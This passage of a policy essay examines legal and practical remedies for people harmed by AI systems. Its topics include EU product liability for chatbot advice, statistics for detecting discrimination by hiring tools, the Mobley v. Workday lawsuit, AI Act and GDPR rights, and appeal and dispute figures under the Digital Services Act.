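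However, the European Union also excludes "information", such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. A provider could argue that a wrong answer about blood clots is information too. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip about grated horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product. A claimant would reply that an e-book only displays what someone wrote, whereas an AI system generates its answer by running. The directive's preamble supports that reply, since it refers to damage that software can cause "through its execution" and holds manufacturers responsible for products designed so that they can develop unexpected behaviour. The directive does not settle whether a chatbot's answer counts as information, and nearly every European claim over bad chatbot advice will depend on that question.

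#### Help with proof

The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But if she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and the company may have to present it in a form she can understand. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses to disclose evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules (such as a duty to keep logs), or if it obviously malfunctioned. The court presumes the causal link if the defect typically causes that kind of damage.

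If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure because the technology is complex, the claimant needs to show only that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the damage. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue about a chatbot's false statements, since providers warn users about them.

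#### Losses left out

The directive provides compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. In Europe, a patient in Winters's position could bring a claim if a court accepted that the answers were part of the product.

The passenger cannot use the directive because she lost only money, and the rejected job applicant cannot use it because it does not cover discrimination. The directive does not cover damage to reputation either, so Holmen would need to show a recognised psychological injury to claim under it. He would have to seek damages for his reputation under defamation law.

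In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims when they depend on a company's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had led to the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The passenger and the applicant therefore still depend mainly on national law and on older European rules that contain little about how to prove what an AI system did.

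### The case against wide liability

A provider earns very little from each answer, however useful it is. Suppose answers to health questions are worth $1 each to users on average, the provider earns one cent per answer, and one answer in 100,000 causes a loss of $5,000. The expected harm is five cents per answer, so users gain far more than they lose. But a provider that had to pay for all the harm would lose an average of four cents per answer. It might refuse health questions altogether, which would most hurt people who cannot afford a doctor. According to the Winters complaint, OpenAI has acknowledged that more than 230 million people use ChatGPT for medical advice each week.

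Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that liability could make AI doctors and lawyers unprofitable, and write that they are "OK with this outcome". They accept it too readily, because many people who get a flawed answer from an AI would otherwise get none. They argue more convincingly that a company liable for its staff's mistakes but not its chatbot's would save on both wages and liability by replacing the staff.

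The arithmetic can also be answered, because the five cents of harm per answer exist whether or not the provider pays. A liable provider could charge six cents for an answer worth $1 and spread the loss over everyone who benefits, instead of leaving one injured person to bear the whole $5,000. This is harder for free services, but advertising or paying subscribers could cover the cost. Under a negligence rule, the provider would pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented.

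None of this justifies protecting the airline. It can check its chatbot against its own rules, and if the chatbot stopped answering questions about refunds, customers could still read the refund page. For general-purpose chatbots, liability should depend on how far the product invited the user to rely on it. An answer that lists possible causes of a numb thigh and recommends a doctor should rarely lead to damages. There is a much stronger case for damages when a chatbot gives a patient a personal treatment plan that discourages them from seeking care.

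### Paying without a lawsuit

An airline can avoid most of these disputes by honouring what its chatbot promised. Air Canada exchanged emails with Moffatt for months and then defended a claim over $650.88. The staff time may well have cost more than the refund. The $200 coupon it offered would have covered less than a third of the loss. A better policy would be to pay any claim below, say, $1,000 if the company's logs contain the chatbot's answer and the customer acted on it. A customer who coaxes the chatbot into promising a free flight has not been misled and should get nothing.

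Providers offer users much less. OpenAI refunds subscriptions only when the law requires it, and a $20 refund would do little to compensate someone who lost his job and home, as Winters says he did.

Insurance can pay for larger losses and spread their cost over many companies. But insurers prefer risks that affect their customers independently, and one faulty update to a popular model could cause errors at thousands of businesses on the same day. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. A deployer should therefore check that its policy covers harm caused by its chatbot.

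#### When the company has no money

Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported that month, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its service. In early December it announced that a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service is to keep running.

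In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on specific assets and the costs of the proceedings generally come first. People with injury claims usually share what remains with other ordinary creditors, in proportion to what each is owed. For example, if $20 million remained and ordinary claims totalled $200 million, each creditor would receive ten cents on the dollar, and a family with a $5 million claim would get $500,000. Pending lawsuits against the company normally stop during the bankruptcy. Buyers in bankruptcy auctions also commonly acquire the business free of old claims, so a new owner can keep earning money from a chatbot while the people it harmed share the proceeds of the sale.

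Claimants then look for someone else who can pay. Harrison Dupré reported that several of the suits against Character.AI also name Google, which funded it. But a court may decide that an investor is not responsible for the product. Compulsory insurance would be more dependable, because in many legal systems the insurer still pays when the insured company is insolvent. Legislators could require it at least for companies that offer health advice or aim chatbots at children, because the injuries can be severe and the companies can be small.

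A compensation fund could cover what insurance does not. The European Union lets member states set up such schemes, with public or private money, for people who go uncompensated because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. Some countries already have schemes that pay people harmed by medicines that were not defective. A fund for AI could charge providers according to how much people use their models and pay fixed amounts for death and serious injury.

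Deciding who qualifies for a fund that compensates people harmed by AI advice would be harder than it is for medicines. Drugs have known side effects and prescription records, but a claim about AI advice would require the conversation and some evidence that the person followed the advice. The fund should therefore secure a failed company's chat logs before the buyer or the bankruptcy court disposes of them.

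## Finding and remedying discrimination

A passenger misled about a refund can point to the answer that misled her, but an applicant ranked lower by software because of her disability has only a rejection. She can't see the other applicants' results, which might reveal the discrimination.

### Why one rejection proves so little

Suppose a screening tool passes 30% of one group of applicants and 20% of another, equally qualified group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The rule covers race, sex and ethnic origin, but the same arithmetic works for age or disability.

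An applicant from the second group has an 80% chance of rejection. If the tool were fair and passed 25% of all applicants, her chance of rejection would still be 75%. She is therefore almost as likely to be rejected by a fair tool as by a biased one.

To detect the gap reliably, an investigator needs about 290 applicants from each group. The usual formula for the number per group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

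where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With rates of 30% and 20%, the result is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

A small employer will rarely have that many applicants. If it has 20 from each group and passes six from one and four from the other, the ratio is again 0.67, but moving one place between the groups would give each five. A large employer's tool can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still disadvantage many people. If it passes 30% of one group and 28% of another, the ratio is 0.93, and it takes about 8,000 applicants per group to detect the gap. Among a million applicants from the second group, 20,000 fewer people would get an interview because of that gap.

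#### Complaint systems that miss the pattern

A complaints office that handles each case separately will miss most discrimination of this kind, even if its staff are careful. They open a rejected application, find a plausible reason for the rejection, such as a gap in employment, and close the case. They may do this correctly 300 times without noticing that the software penalises such gaps mainly in people who have been ill.

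Publishing a list of the systems in use doesn't solve this. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city that lists its algorithms in a public register. They asked eight people from the city administration, civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen's offices to map a tool that caseworkers use to assess welfare claims. The participants identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including that people might be unable to contest a wrong decision. The group was small, and the tool applies written rules rather than using a language model. But someone refused a benefit would be even less likely than these specialists to find a fault in the tool by reading the register.

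A company should record which tool each complaint concerns and look at the complaints together. It should not treat the number of complaints as a measure of discrimination, because some groups are more willing to complain than others and many victims never suspect discrimination. A cluster of complaints about one tool is a good reason to compare pass rates between groups, using everyone the tool has assessed.

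### Paired testing

An investigator with access to the tool can run a paired test instead of waiting for hundreds of real applicants. She submits the same application twice, changing only the name or another sign of group membership. Researchers have long tested employers and landlords this way, using letters from fictitious people. The method is much easier to use with a language model, since software can submit thousands of pairs in a day.

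Pairing also reduces the number of applications needed, because both versions have the same qualifications. Suppose the tool passes only the first version in 12% of pairs, only the second in 2%, and treats both alike in the rest. The gap is again ten percentage points, but about 110 pairs are enough to detect it. Because a model can give different answers to identical prompts, the tester should submit some exact duplicates to see how often results differ by chance.

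*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by having them score about 361,000 résumés with randomly varied names. The models gave women higher scores than similar men, and Black men lower scores than similar white men. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of getting a job by one to three percentage points.

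Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a different racial pattern. When they added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Telling the models not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but failed in these.

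Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the exact figures matter less than the disagreement over which groups are disadvantaged. The bias evidently depends on the model and the instructions it is given. A provider's test of its general-purpose model therefore can't show that an employer's ranking software is unbiased, and the employer has to repeat the test with its own job descriptions and settings.

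A test that changes only names will also miss discrimination through other details. A tool may ignore the name and still mark down anyone who took eight months off work, which would disadvantage people with serious illnesses most. The tester can vary employment gaps too, but the employer may reply that recent experience matters for the job. Comparing real applicants' pass rates would catch such an effect whatever its cause, so a thorough investigation needs both methods.

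### Who can act

| Who | What they can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected applicant | Ask for reasons, complain, sue | She doesn't know how others fared |
| An equality body | Advise her, investigate, and in some countries sue or issue a decision | Powers and budgets vary widely |
| A regulator | Demand records, order changes, impose fines | Its priorities can change with the government |
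| A group of claimants | Pool evidence and share costs | A court must accept that their cases are similar enough |

European law makes the individual's task somewhat easier. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. But she must first obtain those facts. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice turned down a woman, and the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired. However, if the employer refuses to provide any information, a national court may count that against it.

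Equality bodies are public institutions that promote equal treatment and help victims of discrimination. Some can act without an individual victim. In the *Feryn* case of 2008, the Belgian equality body sued a company whose director had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants, although no rejected applicant had come forward. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose decisions are not binding, found that Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements discriminated by sex. Campaign groups brought the complaint after testing the system with their own advertisements. Few individuals could have shown who else had seen an advertisement.

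A regulator's help depends on its willingness to act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US laws against discrimination at work, backed the plaintiff in the leading case on AI in hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group, even unintentionally. Most discrimination by software would fall into that category, though people can still bring private lawsuits.

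Laws can also require an organisation to look for bias without giving anyone a way to challenge it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty on an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but its framework states that it creates no enforceable right. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias each year, but leaves it to other laws to remedy any bias the audits find. Colorado passed a law that went further, requiring employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

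Complainants who can't obtain the statistics may do better to object to the procedure. Pi and colleagues advise people contesting AI to argue from procedural rights as well as technical faults. For example, an applicant doesn't need to know anything about the other candidates to show that an employer ignored her request for reasons. They also warn that success is often partial or reversible, so campaigners need to keep pressing an institution after it promises to change.

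### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs from 2017 onwards at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

#### The vendor as the employer's agent

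Workday argued that it only sold software and that the laws against discrimination by employers did not apply to it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Those laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed it the task of rejecting applicants and choosing whom to advance, which is traditionally part of an employer's job. If so, Workday could be liable as their agent, even though software did the work.

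Lin tested the theory on a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who use it don't know this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the vendor could not be liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She also said that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program plays no role in the hiring decision.

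The provider of a general-purpose model falls somewhere between Workday and the spreadsheet maker. When a recruiter pastes 50 résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best five, the model clearly takes part in the selection. But the provider never agreed to do any hiring and may not know the recruiter is using its model for that. A company that builds ranking software on the model and sells it to employers looks much more like Workday, so Lin's ruling applies more easily to that company than to the model's provider.

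Judge Lin dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency, but let the disparate impact claims proceed. Mobley could plead a pattern on his own because his many rejections all involved the same vendor. Lin contrasted this with an earlier case in which a court would not infer a disparity "from a single data point".

A hundred rejections don't prove discrimination, because a qualified applicant can be rejected that often by chance. If each application has a 5% chance of passing the screening stage, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.6%. If each has a 2% chance, it is 13%. Mobley's rejections were enough to start a lawsuit, but he needs other applicants' results to win it.

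#### Thousands of claimants

In May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) provisionally allowed a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. In a collective action, each person has to opt in. She reasoned that the main question, whether Workday's recommendations disadvantage people over 40, has the same answer for all of them, even if their qualifications differ. Workday had warned that the group might number hundreds of millions. Lin replied that allegations of widespread discrimination are no reason to withhold notice from those affected. Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to their lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026), and more than 15,000 did.

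Workday then argued that the federal law on age discrimination protects only employees, not applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. HR Dive (2026) reported that Lin rejected the argument on March 6, 2026. Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That is relevant to a claim of intentional discrimination, but a tool can disadvantage older people without using anyone's age, for example by favoring recent qualifications.

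On June 22, Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. By early July she had refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case ended, according to Law360's timeline of the lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

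#### The missing statistics

The plaintiffs have had more trouble getting evidence. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe a May 29, 2026 ruling by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. She held that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also held that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to demand that data from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

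Beeler ordered Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire, but these reports cover only one employer out of thousands. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out that the plaintiffs can still subpoena the employers, and that a court or agency may draw its own conclusions if an employer has failed to keep the data. Yet subpoenaing hundreds of companies is slow and expensive, and an individual applicant could not do it.

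The ruling on bias tests also creates a bad incentive, because a company that tests through its lawyers can now advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results from the people affected. The best argument for secrecy is that companies will test more honestly if they don't fear that a plaintiff will see the results. A better rule would protect the lawyers' advice but require companies to disclose the pass rates.

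On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for further classes based on race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features assessed most of the 15,000 people, since each customer chooses whether to switch the features on. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. A hearing is due on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

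Workday says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that did not. This comparison deserves caution, since people joined the case because employers had rejected them and would report rejections from both groups even if the features were biased. A fair comparison would need the pass rates of older and younger applicants at both groups of employers, including applicants who were hired.

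### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two rights that could help a rejected applicant. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with reason to believe someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The complainant need not be a victim, so a disability group could complain about software it had tested. The authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision, and the complainant is not entitled to a ruling, compensation or a new decision on an application. The complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, and unequal pass rates are not automatically a breach.

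Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer, here the employer, of a decision based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment software. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't have to change the decision or disclose how other applicants fared.

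An explanation can still be valuable if it shows the applicant which feature to challenge. For example, an employer could tell a disabled applicant that the software gave her a low score for continuity of employment, rather than only that other candidates were a better match.

The dates on which the rules apply further limit both rights. The chapter containing Articles 85 and 86 began to apply on August 2, 2026. But an amending law, which Cooley reports took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS both give that date. Until then, someone who complains under Article 85 about ranking software has few duties to rely on. An employer can also argue that Article 86 has no practical effect yet, because it depends on systems being classified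 as high-risk. The duty to tell applicants that such a system is in use is also postponed, so many won't know there is anything to ask about.

In the meantime, the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means. An employer may object that a recruiter looked at the ranking and made the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that defence in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, which concerned credit scores. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it.

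### Remedies for a biased decision

The simplest remedy is for a person to reconsider the application. The reviewer should read it without seeing the software's score, since a low score would influence her too. She also needs the power to invite the applicant to an interview. If the employer has already filled the job, it can offer the applicant an interview for the next suitable vacancy.

An employer that reconsiders only the applications of people who complain would miss most of the victims. An employer that finds a fault should therefore repeat its past decisions with a corrected tool or human reviewers, and contact everyone whose result changes. Britain did something like this in August 2020, when students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their school-leaving grades. The students then received their teachers' grades wherever those were higher. Some university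 courses were full by then, so a better grade did not always restore a lost place.

Re-running decisions requires the old applications, which the employer may have deleted. The correction must also be lawful. In the United States, an employer may not add points to the scores of one race or set a lower pass mark for that race. The employer has to remove the feature that causes the gap or show that the feature is necessary for the job.

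Damages are hard to calculate because the statistics show how many people lost out but not who they were. Suppose 1,000 people from the disadvantaged group applied and the tool passed 200 of them, when a fair tool would have passed 300. Then 100 people missed an interview because of the bias, but nobody can tell which of the 800 rejected applicants they were. If one interview in ten leads to a job and a lost job costs $20,000 in pay, the total loss is $200,000. Divided among all 800, it comes to $250 each.

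A collective claim again makes sense for sums this small. Dividing the money equally overcompensates most of the 800 and gives far too little to the ten who would have got a job, but it makes the employer pay for the harm. For unintentional race and sex discrimination, US federal law allows such a group to seek lost pay and court orders but not damages for distress.

Changing the tool protects future applicants. The employer should repeat the paired tests and compare real pass rates after the change and after every model update. Karvonen and Marks found that adding an instruction to be fair is not enough. If the gap persists, the employer should withdraw the tool. Human recruiters discriminate too, so the employer should measure their decisions in the same way.

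### Stereotyped and degrading text

Sometimes a model's output is unfair to a group even though no decision has been made about a particular person. A teacher may ask for short biographies of ten scientists for a worksheet and receive ten men. Another user may get a joke that degrades disabled people. These cases involve no application to reconsider or lost salary to repay, and millions of people have equal reason to be offended.

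If the model picked men and women with equal probability, the worksheet's ten men in a row would come up about once in 1,000 attempts, so this one result suggests a bias, though two men in a row would not. A single example of the degrading joke is enough to prove harm without statistics, because the harm is in the text itself.

A provider can apologise, change the model and publish how often the problem occurred before and after the change. It should not stop the model from discussing the group, because disabled users would then lose answers about benefits and their legal rights. Discrimination law offers less help here than it does with hiring, because it mainly covers areas such as work, housing and services. A user may have a harassment claim if a company's chatbot insults her while she is trying to use a service, but someone who only reads a stereotype in a story usually won't.

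Biased advice is an intermediate case between a biased decision and a stereotype. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues asked models what salary a job applicant should request, changing only the applicant's sex. In one pair of answers, OpenAI's o3 suggested $400,000 for a man and $280,000 for a woman. A woman who follows such advice may earn far less than she could have. But the employer paid what she asked for, the model made no decision about her, and she would discover the difference only if she asked the same question again as a man.

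## Appeals inside the company and to outside dispute bodies

A provider that refuses to correct an output usually makes that decision alone. By contrast, the Digital Services Act lets social media users in the European Union ask a platform to reconsider a refusal and take the dispute to an independent body. Legislators designed this procedure for content that users post, and it covers only a small part of what a chatbot does.

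### From a notice to an outside review

Suppose someone writes on Instagram that a plumber defrauds his customers. Under Article 16 of the DSA, the plumber can send Instagram's owner, Meta, a notice that gives the post's exact address and explains why it is illegal. Meta must confirm receipt, decide, and tell him the outcome and how he can challenge it. Large platforms often fail to meet this duty properly. The consulting firm KPMG compared the platforms' independent audits for 2024/2025 and found negative opinions on it in 43% of the reports.

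If Meta removes the post, Article 17 entitles the author to a statement of reasons. Meta must name the rule or law it applied, describe the facts it relied on, disclose any use of automated tools, and explain how to appeal. The same duty applies if Meta makes the post less visible or suspends the author's account for breaking its rules.

Article 20 then gives the plumber or the author, whichever lost, at least six months to appeal to Meta free of charge. Meta may not leave the appeal entirely to software. The article binds only online platforms, which store users' content and also spread it to the public, and it exempts small companies.

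Under Article 21, the loser can also go to an out-of-court dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent and competent. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports nine such bodies in eight countries. Users don't have to try the platform's own appeal first, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, by the Czech regulator CTU. The body normally has 90 days to decide.

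Users pay the dispute body nothing or a nominal fee, and the body can charge the platform no more than the procedure costs. If the user wins, the platform pays all the body's fees and reimburses the user's reasonable expenses, under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A user who loses does not have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

The platform must engage with the dispute body in good faith, but the body's decision is not binding, and both sides can still go to court.

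Google, Meta and TikTok have warned that this arrangement risks inconsistency and abuse, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity*. A body that earns a fee for each dispute does have a financial reason to attract more disputes, and users may prefer a body that often sides with users. The DSA partly addresses this by forbidding bodies to link their members' pay to the outcome. Charging users half the cost would remove some of the incentive, but few people would pay to recover one deleted photograph.

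### How often users win

Users contested 165 million content moderation decisions through platforms' internal appeals, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Outside bodies handled far fewer disputes. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

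Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* analysed the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms decided 45.3 million internal complaints and fully or partly reversed the original decision in 39% of them. TikTok reversed 46% and YouTube under 10%. Users submitted 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the same period, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided.

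These reversal rates don't measure how often platforms make mistakes, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. YouTube's low rate could mean that its original decisions were better, that it receives weaker complaints, or that it is more reluctant to admit mistakes. YouTube suspended 1.5 million users for repeatedly filing clearly unfounded complaints, which could support either of the last two explanations.

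Platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 outside disputes that reached a decision in that half-year. Maynard suggests that the cases that reach this stage may be stronger, or that platforms may judge themselves too leniently. A third explanation is that platforms often fail to send the reviewer the disputed content.

### Winning by default

When a platform withholds the material needed for a review, the outside body may issue a default decision in the user's favour. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the busiest of these bodies, is based in Ireland and covers six platforms. Two of its *Transparency Reports* show how common default decisions have become there. The first covers its first ten months, ending in August 2025, and the second covers a year beginning in April 2025, so the periods overlap and their totals cannot be added together.

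| | November 2024 to August 2025 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | 9,822 | More than 24,000 |
| Disputes it could accept | 3,337 | About 12,400 |
| Decisions | 1,565 | 10,285 |
| Default decisions for the user | 52% | 72% |
| Platform overruled after a review | 25% | 17% |
| Platform upheld after a review | 23% | 12% |
| Share of reviewed decisions overruled | About 52% | 59% |

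In the second period, users formally won 88% of their cases, but reviewers disagreed with the platform in only 59% of the cases where they saw the content. The 59% is the better guide to the quality of the platforms' decisions, although the cases in which platforms withheld the content may have differed from the rest.

The Appeals Centre asks a platform for the content and waits 30 days. If the user wants a post removed and it is still online, the reviewers can open the user's link and decide without the platform's help. They cannot do this for a post the platform has deleted or an account it has suspended. The Appeals Centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts in the second period, but it could review fewer than 150 of them. It overruled the platform in only 35% of those it reviewed.

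Some platforms told the Appeals Centre they could not find the content behind a suspension. Others sent the text of the user's profile, which was of little use. Some argued that a suspension for repeated violations falls outside Article 21. A user in this position receives a decision in her favour but may still have no account. The Appeals Centre hears from frustrated users every week.

#### YouTube's refusal to share content

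By August 2025 the Appeals Centre had decided only 29 of the 343 eligible disputes about YouTube, which had shared no content with it. Reviewers used links from users in 16 of the decided cases and overruled YouTube in eight of those. The other 13 were default decisions. YouTube also questioned whether some disputes came under the DSA.

A platform can reasonably object on privacy grounds to sending a user's material to an outside organisation. A deleted video may show people who never agreed to have it shared, and an account may contain private information unrelated to the dispute. But an agreement can limit who sees the material, what they use it for, and how long they keep it. YouTube reached a data-sharing agreement with the Appeals Centre after October 2025 and then sent its first content, so privacy need not prevent outside review. YouTube still says that comments under videos are outside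 the DSA.

#### Whether platforms comply

By August 2025, Meta had carried out around 100 decisions against it, about half of those it had responded to. TikTok had responded to 20 and accepted half. In its second report, the Appeals Centre still lacked consistent data on compliance. It had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three civil society groups, mostly about hate speech. It had overruled the platform in 68% of them but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

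User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, systematically asks platforms what they did in response to its recommendations. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work there, report that TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases and Meta in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% against Meta. The first Appeals Centre report makes Meta look much better because it counts only decisions to which Meta responded, and a company can score well on that measure while ignoring most decisions.

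User Rights also often decides by default. In disputes about restricted content that the platform should have supplied, it based 66% of its decisions on missing information. Since the platform can ignore the result, it loses little beyond the fee by withholding the content.

#### False statements about a person

The Appeals Centre would be less useful to the plumber than these figures suggest. It judges whether a platform followed its own rules and does not accept disputes over whether content is illegal, so he could not ask it to decide that the post was defamatory. He could argue that the post broke Meta's rules on harassment, but the Appeals Centre overruled platforms in only 37% of the 79 cases it reviewed where they had left up content reported as harassment or bullying. The figure was 31% of 310 cases for misinformation and 70% for hate speech.

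Reviewers can often recognise a slur by reading the post, but they need outside evidence to check a post's claim that a plumber cheated a customer. A body that reviewed chatbots' false statements about people would need such evidence in most of its cases.

### Appeals against Anthropic's bans

Anthropic publishes figures on appeals, but the appeals come from users whose accounts it has banned. It bans people for breaking its usage policy or terms, or for using Claude from a country where it does not offer it. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for the first half of 2026, and an earlier edition of the same page, Anthropic (2026), gives those for the second half of 2025. The last three rows of the table are calculated from these figures.

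| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Bans overturned per 10,000 | 12 | 37 |

The number of bans rose about eightfold, and the number overturned rose almost 25-fold. Banned users were no more likely to appeal than before, but those who did were three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake as it expanded enforcement, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban. Some appeals may also concern bans from the previous half-year. Anthropic gives no reasons for the overturned bans, so the figures don't show why more appeals succeeded.

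They also leave the number of wrongful bans very uncertain. If every wrongly banned user appealed and Anthropic judged every appeal correctly, there were 42,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026. If the users who did not appeal had cases as good as those who did, there were about 1.2 million. The true number is probably in between, because an innocent user has more reason to appeal than a spammer with a hundred accounts.

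Ban appeals are much easier to handle than complaints about an output, because a banned user knows what happened and Anthropic has a record of the account and its decision. Someone whom Claude falsely accuses of fraud has no ban to appeal. Anthropic's page also includes the number of child-safety reports and links to figures on legal requests, but it has no figure for complaints about Claude's answers. A low rate of successful ban appeals is therefore not evidence of how Anthropic treats people harmed by those answers.

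### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the EU placed ChatGPT under the strictest level of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine because it can search the web when answering. A search engine becomes "very large" under the law at 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

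OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. It must assess the risks its service creates for society, including risks to fundamental rights, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. It must also undergo an independent audit every year and set up a separate compliance department, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Outside researchers can request data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

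None of these duties gives a harmed person the right to a decision on her own complaint. OpenAI could conclude that ChatGPT sometimes generates false criminal records, reduce how often this happens, and still refuse to correct the output about a particular man. It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the chat function does not always search the web. They think there is a case for treating that function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not yet decided.

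#### Whether Articles 20 and 21 cover an answer

The rights to an internal appeal and an outside review apply to online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so the designation does not create these rights. They could still apply to a part of ChatGPT that meets the definition of a platform.

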